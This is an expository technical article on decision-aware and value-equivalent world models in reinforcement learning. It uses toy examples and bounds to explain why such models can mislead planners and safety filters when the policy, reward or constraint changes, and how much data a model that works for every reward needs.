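# Brittleness of decision-aware world models when the policy, task or constraint changes

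## Learned world models and the two ways of training them

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an agent's actions. Engineers use one to plan, to train a controller on simulated experience, or to estimate how well a controller would perform before running it on a real machine. Most world models learn to predict the next state of the environment as accurately as possible. A decision-aware world model instead learns to support good decisions for a chosen objective, and its training allows errors about anything irrelevant to that objective. This can make the model smaller and more useful for that objective, but it may be unreliable when reused with a different policy, a different reward, or a safety check not considered during training.

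### Policies, rewards and constraints

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $M(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the future depends on the past only through the current state.

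Take a floor-cleaning robot in a house. Its state includes its position, its battery charge, where the dust lies and where the dog's water bowl stands. Its actions are to drive, turn or stop, and its reward is the dust it picks up. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

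$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(s,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots\big].$$

Here $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the states that follow $s$, and $a_0, a_1, \dots$ are the actions that the policy chooses.

The return of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is this quantity averaged over starting states. A task is a reward function to maximise in a given environment, so changing the task changes what the robot earns reward for but not the house or the motors. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, makes the same distinction, with one reward function for each task and a separate transition rule for each environment.

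Safety is usually represented by a constraint cost $c(s,a)$, a signal separate from reward. For the robot, it might equal 1 whenever a wheel passes the edge of the stairs and 0 otherwise. The designer may require the expected total cost to stay below a limit, or require that the cost never occur. A safety filter, or shield, enforces such a rule while the robot runs. It predicts the outcome of the policy's proposed action and, if that outcome looks unsafe, substitutes another action, such as stopping. A model can also be used for a counterfactual check, which predicts what would happen if the agent took other actions from the same situation. Strictly, these are predictions about interventions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, avoid the word "counterfactual" for them because its technical sense also requires holding fixed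 the chance events of one particular past episode.

A robot with a camera never sees its state directly. Many world models therefore contain an encoder, a network that compresses the observations into an internal summary called the latent state. The model makes all its predictions from this summary. If the encoder leaves out the water bowl, no planner or safety filter that works on the latent state can recover it.

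### Training for prediction

The common way to fit a model $\hat{M}$ is maximum likelihood. Given a record $\mathcal{D}$ of observed transitions, training adjusts the model so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the next states that actually occurred:

$$\max_{\hat{M}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \hat{M}(s' \mid s,a)\right].$$

The main argument for this formula is that it includes neither the reward nor the policy. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, says the reason to build a world model at all is to separate dynamics from objectives, so that an agent learns once how the environment responds to its actions and then needs only a new reward function for each new task.

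A theorem gives this hope a limited backing. Suppose that on the states and actions in the data the learned transitions differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon_M$ on average, and that the policy $\pi$ under evaluation differs from the one that collected the data by at most $\epsilon_\pi$ in any state. Both differences are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. Then, in the version that Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give, the error in the predicted return satisfies

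$$\left|J_{\hat{M}}(\pi) - J_{M}(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_M} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right).$$

The bound depends on the reward only through its largest size, $R_{\max}$, so the same guarantee covers every reward function of that size. It depends on the policy through $\epsilon_\pi$, and the guarantee is weak when the policy changes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the bracket is about 14,000 times $R_{\max}$, while two returns can differ by at most 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only when the bracket is smaller than about 0.014, which requires a very accurate model and a policy very close to the one that collected the data.

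The argument against likelihood is that it wastes the model's capacity. A network of limited size that must predict everything will use part of its capacity on the carpet's pattern and the curtains' movement, because the likelihood counts an error about the curtains the same as an error about the stairs. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the underlying problem objective mismatch. Training maximises likelihood while control maximises reward, and improving one need not improve the other. They demonstrated this with a model for balancing a pole on a moving cart, altering only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's likelihood on held-out data slightly improved.

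### Training for decisions

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called the fitting of a full probabilistic model "an overkill" and proposed a loss that measures errors in value. Choose a class $\mathcal{V}$ of possible value functions. In general form the loss is

$$\min_{\hat{M}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}} \; \max_{V \in \mathcal{V}} \left| \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'' \sim \hat{M}(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V(s'')] \right|^2 .$$

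The first expectation is the average value of the next state in the real environment, and the second is the same average under the model. Since nobody knows the true value function in advance, the loss takes a maximum over $\mathcal{V}$, which is reached by the function on which the model does worst. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a penalty for the largest control-relevant mistake the model could cause. Other decision-aware methods use only the agent's current value estimate instead of the class $\mathcal{V}$. MuZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules, trains its model to predict only rewards, values and the choices of its own planner.

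The water bowl shows how the two losses differ. Suppose the robot drives forward, certainly tips the bowl, and loses no dust by it, so that the next state has a value of 12 whether the bowl is upright or on its side. Under likelihood, a model that gives the spill a probability of 1% has a loss of $-\log 0.01$, about 4.6, on that transition, against 0.01 for a model that gives it 99%. Under the value-aware loss, with a class $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that reflect only dust, both models have a loss of zero. Now suppose the owner adds a constraint cost of 1 for each spill. The model that never learned about spills predicts a cost of 0.01 where the true cost is 1, and a safety filter that uses it will let the robot drive on. A decision-aware model does keep hazards that happen to reduce reward, such as the stairs, since a robot at the bottom of them collects no more dust.

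Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how planning success depends on which variables a model predicts badly. Their agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Six of the twelve state variables are relevant to this task, and the other six, including a colour and a bit that flips at every step, are not. The researchers added noise to chosen variables in the true dynamics. Two of the resulting models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other, but planning succeeded 97% of the time with the model whose noise fell only on irrelevant variables and 37% of the time with the model whose noise fell mainly on relevant ones.

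They then changed the task but kept the world the same. In the new version, the colour decides which of two cells is the goal, and the other cell becomes a hazard that ends the episode. The success rate of a model with noise on the colour fell from 97% in the original task to 82%, while a model with the same amount of noise on the flipping bit stayed at 97%. Because the researchers injected these errors by hand, the result doesn't show how often decision-aware training produces such a model. It does show that whether an error matters depends on the task, so a harmless error can become dangerous when the objective changes.

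The same experiments show that building task relevance into the loss in the simplest way can reduce success. When Wang and colleagues trained neural networks with extra weight on the six relevant variables, success fell to 35%, from 75% with equal weights. Networks that ignored the irrelevant variables altogether succeeded 4% of the time, because their simulated trajectories drifted away from the training data. Weighting state variables by hand is cruder than using a value-aware loss, but the drift shows that a model may need some apparently useless detail to keep its predictions from drifting.

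The main objection to decision-aware models is that they may not be reusable when the policy or task changes. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that training a model purely on value targets does nothing to keep it accurate once the policy drifts. Wei and colleagues add that many different models can lead to the same optimal policy, so success at the original task does not show which of them training has found. They also note that some decision-aware methods bias the model on purpose. In one method they review, the model tends to place goals nearer than they are, which speeds up learning when rewards are rare. They write that it is unclear whether this bias helps or harms in another task. A safety filter that needs true distances might be unreliable with such a model.

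Yu and colleagues conclude that a model's fidelity is well defined only relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes, including constraints. Value equivalence makes that dependence exact by requiring a model and its environment to produce the same value updates for a stated set of policies and functions.

### What can change and what can go wrong

Three changes matter for a model already in use. The first is a new policy in the same task. The robot still earns reward for dust, but an engineer wants to know how a different route through the house would do. The reward and the dynamics stay fixed, while the agent visits other states and takes other actions there. The second is a new reward, such as one for quiet operation. Every value function changes with it, and the model must now predict noise, which may never have influenced a dust-related value. The third is a new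 constraint or safety check, such as the rule about the water bowl. Mathematically, a constraint cost behaves like another reward function, and its expected total obeys the same equations. A rule that something must *never* happen is stricter, because one missed prediction is enough to break it and an average over many predictions can hide the miss. When a model faces any of these changes without further training, researchers call it zero-shot transfer.

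The training loss is one of at least four possible causes of failure after such a change. It is the cause when it did not require the model to represent what the new use depends on, as with the bowl. In that case, neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network will help, because the model already has a perfect score.

Limited capacity is a separate cause, and it also affects likelihood-trained models. A small network that tries to predict the whole house may predict everything in it poorly, including the bowl. In experiments on simulated robots, Wei and colleagues compared likelihood training with a loss weighted by the sensitivity of the value function. The two reached about the same solution when the network was large, but the weighted loss did better when the network had fewer layers or when the researchers added distracting variables to the state. This suggests that the advantage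 of decision-aware training shrinks as capacity grows, which weakens the case for accepting a less reusable model.

Both kinds of training can fail when the data are narrow. Lambert and colleagues point out that an agent learning one task gathers most of its data along the paths to that task's goal. In their pole-balancing experiments, models fitted by likelihood to such data did not accurately describe the rest of the state space. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. At pickup, the network set the variable for carrying the key to 0.19, below the 0.5 needed to open the door, and the planner never reached the goal. Safety checks are especially vulnerable to this problem. If a careful policy collected the data, the robot always turned away from the stairs, so the data contain no example of the action the filter has to judge.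 A model can then predict the logged behaviour well and still be wrong about the alternatives, a distinction Yu and colleagues stress.

The fourth source is the planner or a stored value function, rather than the model's predictions. Planners often simulate only a few steps and then add a stored estimate of all later reward. If the reward changes, that estimate still reflects the old task, so the plan can be bad even if every simulated step is correct. Planners also search for actions with high predicted value, so they tend to find actions whose value the model overestimates. This is called model exploitation, and improving the model's average accuracy does not remove it. Search depth also matters, since in the grid world, noise on relevant variables did more damage the further ahead the planner looked, even with the same model.

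Experimenters can test the four separately. They can replace the learned model with the true dynamics and keep the planner, which exposes a faulty planner or stale value function. They can also widen the data or enlarge the network while holding the loss fixed, or change only the loss. Published experiments often change several of these at once. Wei and colleagues mention a decision-aware agent, TD-MPC, which its developers pretrained on 80 tasks and then fine-tuned on new ones, where it did almost twice as well as an agent trained from scratch. The developers did not examine the accuracy of the learned model, so the gain could have come from the model, the encoder, the stored value function, or the breadth of the data.

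## What value equivalence guarantees when the policy, reward or constraint changes

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined value equivalence through the Bellman operator, the one-step update that many planning methods repeat until they arrive at a policy's value. Write $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the true transition probabilities and $\hat{P}$ for the model's. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that gives each state a number, the update is

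$$(\mathcal{T}_{\pi} v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\; s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \right],$$

the reward now plus the discounted number of the state where the agent lands. Repeating the update from any starting function leads to the value function $V^{\pi}$. A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, and so its own update $\hat{\mathcal{T}}_{\pi}$. Choose a set $\Pi$ of policies and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions. The model is value equivalent to the environment with respect to these two sets if

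$$\hat{\mathcal{T}}_{\pi} v = \mathcal{T}_{\pi} v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

The set of policies and the set of functions describe how the engineer intends to use the model. Value equivalence doesn't constrain the model outside these sets, so a model can satisfy it and still predict next states that never occur.

A delivery robot can take one of two routes. Route A leads to a hall that is empty with probability 0.6 and crowded with probability 0.4. The robot then walks through the hall, earns a reward of 10 whether or not it is crowded, and the episode ends. Route B avoids the hall and earns 8. The episodes are short, so we set $\gamma = 1$. Suppose a model of this task is correct except that it always predicts an empty hall after Route A. The true value of Route A is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 10 = 10$, and its value under the model is also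 10. The model is wrong about the hall 40% of the time, but it is value equivalent for every policy and for every function that gives the empty and crowded halls the same value.

### Larger sets admit fewer models

Each pair of a policy and a function imposes one equation per state on the model. Adding a policy or a function adds equations and removes none, so any model that satisfies the equations for the larger sets also satisfies those for the smaller ones. The true environment satisfies every equation, and when the sets contain all policies and all functions, it is the only model that does. If the chosen network cannot represent the true environment, none of the models it can represent satisfies them all.

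The hall example shows this. Let $\hat{p}$ be the probability that a model gives to the empty hall after Route A. The walking values are 10 in both halls, so the model must satisfy $10\hat{p} + 10(1-\hat{p}) = 10$, which holds for every $\hat{p}$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the designer adds a function that is worth 11 in the empty hall and 1 in the crowded one. Its true average is 7, so the model must also satisfy $11\hat{p} + (1-\hat{p}) = 7$, which holds only for $\hat{p} = 0.6$.

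In larger problems, the class of value-equivalent models shrinks slowly as policies and functions are added. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, a transition table has $(|\mathcal{S}|-1)|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ free parameters. Grimm and colleagues proved that, when the rewards are known, $m$ linearly independent policies and $k$ linearly independent functions leave a class of at most $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk)$ dimensions. One of their test environments, a grid world of four connected rooms, has 68 states and four actions, so its transition table has 18,224 free parameters. Four policies that cover all the actions, together with ten value functions, can leave a class with as many as 15,776 dimensions.

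That freedom makes the idea attractive because a smaller or simpler network may find a model in a large class. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for planning towards goals with imperfect models, treats two predicted states as equivalent if the value function for the current goal gives them the same value. A prediction therefore only has to land on the correct level set of that function. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives a maze example. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, the optimal value of a cell is $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is its distance from the goal. A model can then move the agent to the wrong cell at the right distance without any error in value.

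### The guarantee extends to combinations

Grimm and colleagues state that value equivalence on $\mathcal{V}$, the set of functions the designer lists, implies equivalence on its span, the set of all weighted sums of those functions. Expected values are linear, so a model that gives the right average for both $v_1$ and $v_2$ also gives the right average for $3v_1 - 2v_2$. The argument requires that the model's rewards are exact or that the weights add up to 1. Otherwise, a reward error and a transition error can cancel on the listed functions, but they may not cancel on a new combination.

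The extension is even broader for policies, because the weights may differ from state to state. Any policy is a state-by-state mixture of the policies that always take one fixed action, so equivalence for those policies, one per action, gives equivalence for all policies on the same functions. Covering every function is far more demanding, because it takes as many functions as there are states.

Two functions are enough in the example of the two halls. A function can be written as a pair of numbers, with its value for the empty hall first, and the pairs $(10,10)$ and $(11,1)$ span every function on the two halls. If the owner later decides that the crowded hall pays nothing, the new pair is $(10,0)$, which equals $(11,1) - 0.1 \times (10,10)$. A constraint cost of 1 for entering the crowded hall gives the pair $(0,1)$, which equals $0.11 \times (10,10) - 0.1 \times (11,1)$. A model trained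 to be right on the original two pairs will therefore correctly predict an expected cost of $0.11 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 7 = 0.4$ for Route A, even though it was not trained on the constraint.

When a problem has thousands of states and only a handful of value functions, a new cost may fall outside their span, depending on how the designer chose the functions. Grimm and colleagues propose using the features from which the agent builds its value estimates. If those estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, a model that is equivalent on the features is as good as any other model for that agent. This guarantee covers a new constraint only if the same features can also express the constraint's expected total cost.

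### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition leaves the designer to pick functions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed that choice. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the environment:

$$\hat{V}^{\pi} = V^{\pi} \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

Proper value equivalence comes from requiring the model and the environment to agree after $k$ Bellman updates instead of one, and letting $k$ grow without limit. An equivalent condition that is easier to train on is that, for each policy $\pi$ in the set, the model's one-step update for $\pi$ leaves the policy's true value function $V^{\pi}$ unchanged. The model only has to be right about each policy's own value function, and can be wrong when one policy's update is applied to another policy's value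 function.

Their main result concerns deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. If a model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, planning in the model produces an optimal policy for the environment. For finite problems the proof fits in one line. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the best deterministic policy in the model and $\pi^*$ the best in the environment. Then

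$$V^{\hat{\pi}} = \hat{V}^{\hat{\pi}} \ge \hat{V}^{\pi^*} = V^{\pi^*}.$$

Both equalities follow from proper value equivalence, and the inequality holds because $\hat{\pi}$ is optimal in the model. Since $\pi^*$ is optimal in the environment, $\hat{\pi}$ is too.

Unlike the 2020 version, this class generally contains many models even when $\Pi$ includes all policies. Suppose that part of the state never affects the value of any policy in the set, as the water bowl never affects the dust collected by a robot whose choices ignore the bowl. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class is larger by constructing a model that fixes the irrelevant part at one value. In the house example, the bowl in this model always stands upright, whatever the robot does.

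A value-equivalent model can also mispredict the agent's own movement. In the four-room grid, the researchers sampled a model that was properly value equivalent for all policies and followed the environment's optimal policy in it. The predicted paths contained many diagonal steps, which the real grid does not allow, but these errors cancel in the total value. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which different immediate rewards and different futures cancel when a value function adds them up. A rule about collisions applies to individual steps, so errors that cancel in the value can still make the model wrong about collisions.

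Even for the original reward, the planning result is also fragile because it requires value equivalence for all deterministic policies, of which the four-room grid has $4^{68}$, or about $10^{41}$. Grimm and colleagues point out that omitting even one can invalidate the result. If the omitted policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it, and a planner will then choose a worse policy. The result also doesn't extend to the values of policies that choose actions at random, which, unlike deterministic ones, can take different actions each time they return to a state. The paper gives an environment and a model that agree on the value of every deterministic policy but disagree on that of a random one. This matters for constraints because the best policy under a limit on expected cost is often random.

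At the other extreme, proper value equivalence for a single policy rules out very little. For any policy $\pi$, suppose a model keeps the agent in its current state $s$ and gives it a reward of $(1-\gamma)V^{\pi}(s)$ at every step, whatever action it takes. The discounted sum of these rewards is $V^{\pi}(s)$, so the model is properly value equivalent for $\pi$. But it can't be used to compare actions, because it gives every action in a state the same value. The proofs in the 2021 paper use models of this kind.

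MuZero is closer to this extreme than its success might suggest. Grimm and colleagues showed, under a smoothness assumption and for a simplified version of the algorithm, that minimising MuZero's loss also minimises an upper bound on the proper value equivalence error for a single policy, the one that collects the data. MuZero also fits the reward at each step, which rules out the motionless model, but its loss does not cover the full set of policies that the planning theorem requires. When Grimm and colleagues added the value functions of earlier policies to the loss, the median score on 57 Atari games improved slightly.

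### The error for any policy and any cost

An exact formula shows what happens outside the chosen sets. Fix a policy and let $c$ be any signal that depends on the state and action, such as a reward or a constraint cost. Treat $c$ as a list with one entry per state, and let $P$ and $\hat{P}$ be the tables of state-to-state probabilities under this policy in the environment and in the model. The true expected total $V$ and the model's estimate $\hat{V}$ satisfy

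$$V = c + \gamma P V, \qquad \hat{V} = c + \gamma \hat{P} \hat{V}.$$

Subtract the equation for $V$ from the equation for $\hat{V}$, then add and subtract $\gamma \hat{P} V$:

$$\hat{V} - V = \gamma \hat{P}(\hat{V} - V) + \gamma(\hat{P} - P)V.$$

Collecting the terms in $\hat{V} - V$ on the left gives

$$\hat{V} - V = \gamma\,(I - \gamma \hat{P})^{-1}(\hat{P} - P)V.$$

The inverse exists because each row of $\hat{P}$ sums to 1 and $\gamma$ is below 1. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) uses the same inverse to write a policy's value as $V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} c$.

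The term $(\hat{P} - P)V$ is the model's one-step error in predicting the true value of the next state. The inverse equals $I + \gamma \hat{P} + \gamma^2 \hat{P}^2 + \dots$, so it adds up those errors along the model's predicted trajectory, discounting later ones. If the one-step error is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the total is at most $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $99\epsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

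The formula assumes that the engineer knows $c$ exactly, for example from a rule that defines which states are forbidden. If the model also learns the cost signal, this adds a further error, $(I - \gamma\hat{P})^{-1}(\hat{c} - c)$.

Training for value equivalence reduces $(\hat{P} - P)v$ for the functions $v$ in the set, under the policies in the set. If the new $V$ lies in the span of those functions, the error is small or zero. Otherwise, training doesn't directly limit the error. A new reward or constraint changes only $V$. A new policy changes $V$ and also brings in the rows of $P$ and $\hat{P}$ for actions that the old policies may never have taken.

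The error is still bounded if the new value function $V$ is outside the span of the functions that training covered but differs from some function in the span by at most $\delta$ in any state. For a policy in the set, with exact equivalence and exact rewards, the error is at most $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $198\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. A cost between 0 and 1 per step has an expected discounted total between 0 and 100, so this bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below about 0.5, which is half a percent of the possible range.

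The formula holds for every learned model, regardless of the training method. When likelihood training succeeds, $(\hat{P} - P)V$ is small simultaneously for all functions $V$ of limited size.

### Three changes in the two halls

At the start of Route A, the model moves a probability of 0.4 from the crowded hall to the empty one, so the formula gives an error of 0.4 times the difference between the two halls' values. The formula still works with $\gamma = 1$ because every episode ends after two steps.

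| Use of the model | Empty hall | Crowded hall | True total for Route A | Model's total for Route A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy: walk | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| New policy: run | 11 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| New reward: the crowded hall pays 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| New constraint: a cost of 1 for entering the crowded hall | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Suppose an engineer is choosing between having the robot run on Route A and having it take Route B, which earns 8. The model predicts that running earns 11, but it really earns 7, so the engineer picks the worse option. The error shrinks if the robot replans once it sees which hall it has entered. The model is right about what running earns in each hall, so the robot would run in the empty hall and walk in the crowded one, earning $0.6 \times 11 + 0.4 \times 10 = 10.6$ on average, close to the predicted 11. Replanning from real observations can hide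 a model's errors in this way, but an offline evaluation of a fixed policy has no such correction.

Replanning does not help with the new reward. The planner compares 10 for Route A with 8 for Route B and sends the robot into the halls, where it earns 6 on average. By the time the robot sees the crowd, Route B is no longer available.

The clearest failure involves the constraint. Suppose the expected cost must not exceed 0.2. The model predicts a cost of 0 for Route A, so a planner will always take it, but its true expected cost is 0.4, twice the limit. With the right probabilities, the planner would take Route A half the time, for an expected reward of 9 and an expected cost of exactly 0.2. If the robot must *never* enter a crowded hall, Route A is ruled out, but a safety filter that relies on the model would approve it every time.

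All of this holds even if the robot can only walk. A policy is then a probability $q$ of taking Route A, and its value is $10q + 8(1-q)$ in both the environment and the model. The model is therefore properly value equivalent for every policy, deterministic or random. Its reward predictions will pass every test and planning in it is optimal, but it misses the constraint completely. Four in ten of the recorded trips along Route A end in the crowded hall, so an engineer who compared predicted halls with recorded ones would find the fault immediately.

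### Likelihood training with too little capacity

A likelihood-trained model can make the same mistake. Suppose that for each action, the model must give one next state a fixed probability of, say, 0.99 and spread the rest over the others. The likelihood is highest when that state is the most frequent one, which after Route A is the empty hall. The predicted chance of a crowded hall is then at most 0.01, so all the errors in the table follow almost unchanged. Many practical models predict a single outcome in a similar way, so training on next states does not by itself make a model safe to reuse.

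If the likelihood-trained model's probabilities can take any values, the best fit becomes 0.6 and 0.4, and every entry in the table is correct. The same flexibility would not correct a model trained only on walking values, because its loss is already zero.

When model capacity stays limited, value-based training can do better on the original task. Grimm and colleagues show this in a world with three states. Every arrival in state 1 gives a reward of 1, and states 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1. From state 1, action $a$ returns to state 1 with probability 0.6 and leads to state 2 with probability 0.4. Action $b$ returns to state 1 with probability 0.4 and leads to states 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, respectively. Action $a$ is better because it returns to state 1 more often. The model has one adjustable number per action, the probability of state 2, and must split the remaining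 probability equally between states 1 and 3.

Maximum likelihood matches the probability of state 2, which gives action $a$ a 0.3 chance of returning and action $b$ a 0.4 chance, so a planner picks the wrong action. The value-based fit comes as close as it can to the true chance of returning. It estimates 0.5 for action $a$ and 0.4 for action $b$, so the planner picks correctly.

To achieve this, the value-based model has to distort the rest of the distribution. It predicts that action $a$ leads to state 2 with probability 0, when the true probability is 0.4, and to state 3 with probability 0.5, when the true probability is 0. If an engineer adds a constraint on entering state 2, the likelihood-trained model predicts the correct 0.4 and the value-based model predicts 0. If the constraint concerns state 3, both are wrong, since the likelihood-trained model predicts 0.3 and the value-based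 model predicts 0.5. Limited capacity therefore causes errors in both kinds of model, and the training loss determines which predictions are wrong.

Experiments in the same paper confirm the advantage on the original task. The researchers trained models by both methods on data from random actions, restricted their capacity to various degrees, and scored the resulting policies in the four-room grid, a ball-catching game and pole balancing. The value-equivalent models did better, in some cases by a wide margin, and the gap was largest under the tightest restrictions. The experiments did not test whether the models could be reused after a change in the reward or the addition of a constraint.

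### Which rewards reveal the dynamics

One reward can leave the dynamics undetermined, and whether many rewards would determine them depends on what must match for each reward. Batra considers transition tables that have the same optimal actions for every possible reward on states and actions. Tables that meet this condition can still differ. Two tables meet it exactly when one fixed matrix $L$ converts the values under one table into the values under the other, for every policy and every reward. The differences in value between actions then agree, but the values themselves may not.

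That gap matters for constraints. In one of Batra's examples, with two states and $\gamma = 0.8$, the matrix is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & -0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If a policy's true expected total cost is 10 from the first state and 11 from the second, multiplying by $L$ gives 9.9 and 10.8 in the other table. With a limit of 10.9, the policy would appear to satisfy the limit from the second state when it actually exceeds it. Such a model can rank actions correctly under any new reward, including one with a penalty subtracted, and still be unreliable for checking a total against a fixed limit. Rewards that depend on the next state are more informative. If the agent has a real choice in at least one state, they determine almost every transition table whose entries are all positive.

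Letcher and colleagues show that, with a single reward, knowing the values of all policies at all discount factors can still leave the transitions undetermined. They construct such cases for any number of states from four upwards. If there are at least as many rewards as states, the values determine the transitions completely for almost every choice of rewards. If an action has at most $N$ possible outcomes and the modeller knows which they are, $N-1$ rewards are almost always enough. Route A has two possible outcomes, and one reward that distinguishes them, such as the payment for running, was enough.

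Their experiments suggest that the requirement can be mild in practice. They trained agents to estimate values without an explicit model, then searched for the transitions most consistent with those estimates. For a simulated two-jointed arm trained to reach only four positions, the recovered model predicted the motion very accurately, with a normalised squared error of 0.00012. Policies trained inside that model were close to optimal on goals the agent had never seen, including one that asked for a particular joint velocity.

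This is the best evidence here that training on a few rewards can produce a widely reusable model, but the conditions were favourable. The arm moves deterministically and has few variables, and its velocity determines its later positions, so an agent needs accurate information about velocity to value positions correctly. The water bowl has no such effect on the dust, so a designer who wants the model to represent the bowl must include a reward or cost that depends on it.

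## How much more data a model for every reward needs

A designer who knows which rewards and costs will matter can train a model on them, but one who doesn't know needs a model that is accurate for all of them. Learning theorists measure the extra data this requires in episodes of experience. In the usual setting there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, an episode lasts $H$ steps, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so an episode's total is at most $H$. The quantity of interest is the number of episodes the agent must run to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected total is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. If the agent sees the reward while it explores, it needs about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms.

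### Exploring without a reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, split learning into two phases. The agent first explores without any reward, then receives a reward function and must plan for it using only the recorded data. They proved that, for small $\epsilon$, about $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough for any number of reward functions, even if an adversary designs them after the data are collected. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee this with fewer than about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The number of episodes needed therefore grows with $S^2$, whereas for a single reward it grows with $S$.

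With 1,000 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\epsilon = 0.2$ (1% of the largest possible total reward), the formula for a single reward gives 40 million episodes, and the lower bound for every reward gives 40 billion. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only the rough ratio of 1,000 means much. The upper bound for every reward is even less useful as a forecast, because it includes a further term, $S^4AH^7/\epsilon$, which becomes negligible as $\epsilon$ shrinks but is much larger than the main term at these values.

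The extra factor of $S$ arises because planning for every reward requires learning more about each action. To plan for one reward, the agent roughly needs the average value of the next state, and the accuracy of an average depends on the number of samples, not on the number of possible next states. To plan for every reward, it needs the whole distribution over next states, because a later reward may fall on states whose probabilities it has misjudged. The proof of the lower bound uses a state with many almost equally likely successors and exponentially many reward functions. An agent that does well on all of these rewards must have identified the transition probabilities. Value equivalence likewise becomes a stricter requirement on the model as its set of functions grows.

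To explore, the algorithm takes each state and time step in turn, sets a temporary reward of 1 for being there, and runs an ordinary learning method to find policies that reach it. It then runs a random mixture of these policies and records how often each transition occurs. These frequencies form the maximum-likelihood model, fitted with full capacity to data that cover the environment. For any policy and any reward, the model's predicted total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the true total, averaged over starting states. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) presents an algorithm designed to reduce this error directly for every policy under every reward.

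This guarantee suits a new policy or a new expected cost, but it is weak for hazards. Suppose the cost is 1 if the robot falls down the stairs during an episode. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the predicted probability of a fall may be wrong by up to 0.2. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 40,000 times as many episodes, because the number of episodes grows with $1/\epsilon^2$. The algorithm also temporarily rewards the robot for reaching the bottom of the stairs, so this kind of exploration belongs in a simulator or on a robot its owner is willing to break.

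### From one reward to all rewards

Designers rarely need a model that works for *every* reward. In *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) studied an agent that explores without a reward and must then solve $N$ tasks. They proved that about $\log(N)H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough, while learning the tasks one at a time would take $N$ times as many episodes as learning one. Their agent chooses the action with the highest score, and an action scores high if the agent has rarely tried it or if it leads to places the agent has rarely visited. They note that data collected for one task may include little from regions that matter only to other tasks.

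The logarithm appears because the proof has to hold for all $N$ rewards at once, so it makes the chance of failure on each one $N$ times smaller, which takes only slightly more data. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6 and that of a million is 13.8. It reaches 1,000, the factor of $S$ in the example, only when $N$ is about $10^{434}$. The amount of data that grows with $S^2$ therefore covers an effectively unlimited list of rewards, including any that someone chooses because the data happen to be misleading about them, while the amount that grows with the logarithm covers only rewards chosen without regard to the data.

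How much data the agent needs also depends on whether it receives each reward as a formula or only as samples, such as ratings that people attach to the recorded steps. With samples, the agent must estimate each reward function as well as the dynamics, so no finite amount of data is enough for an unlimited number of rewards.

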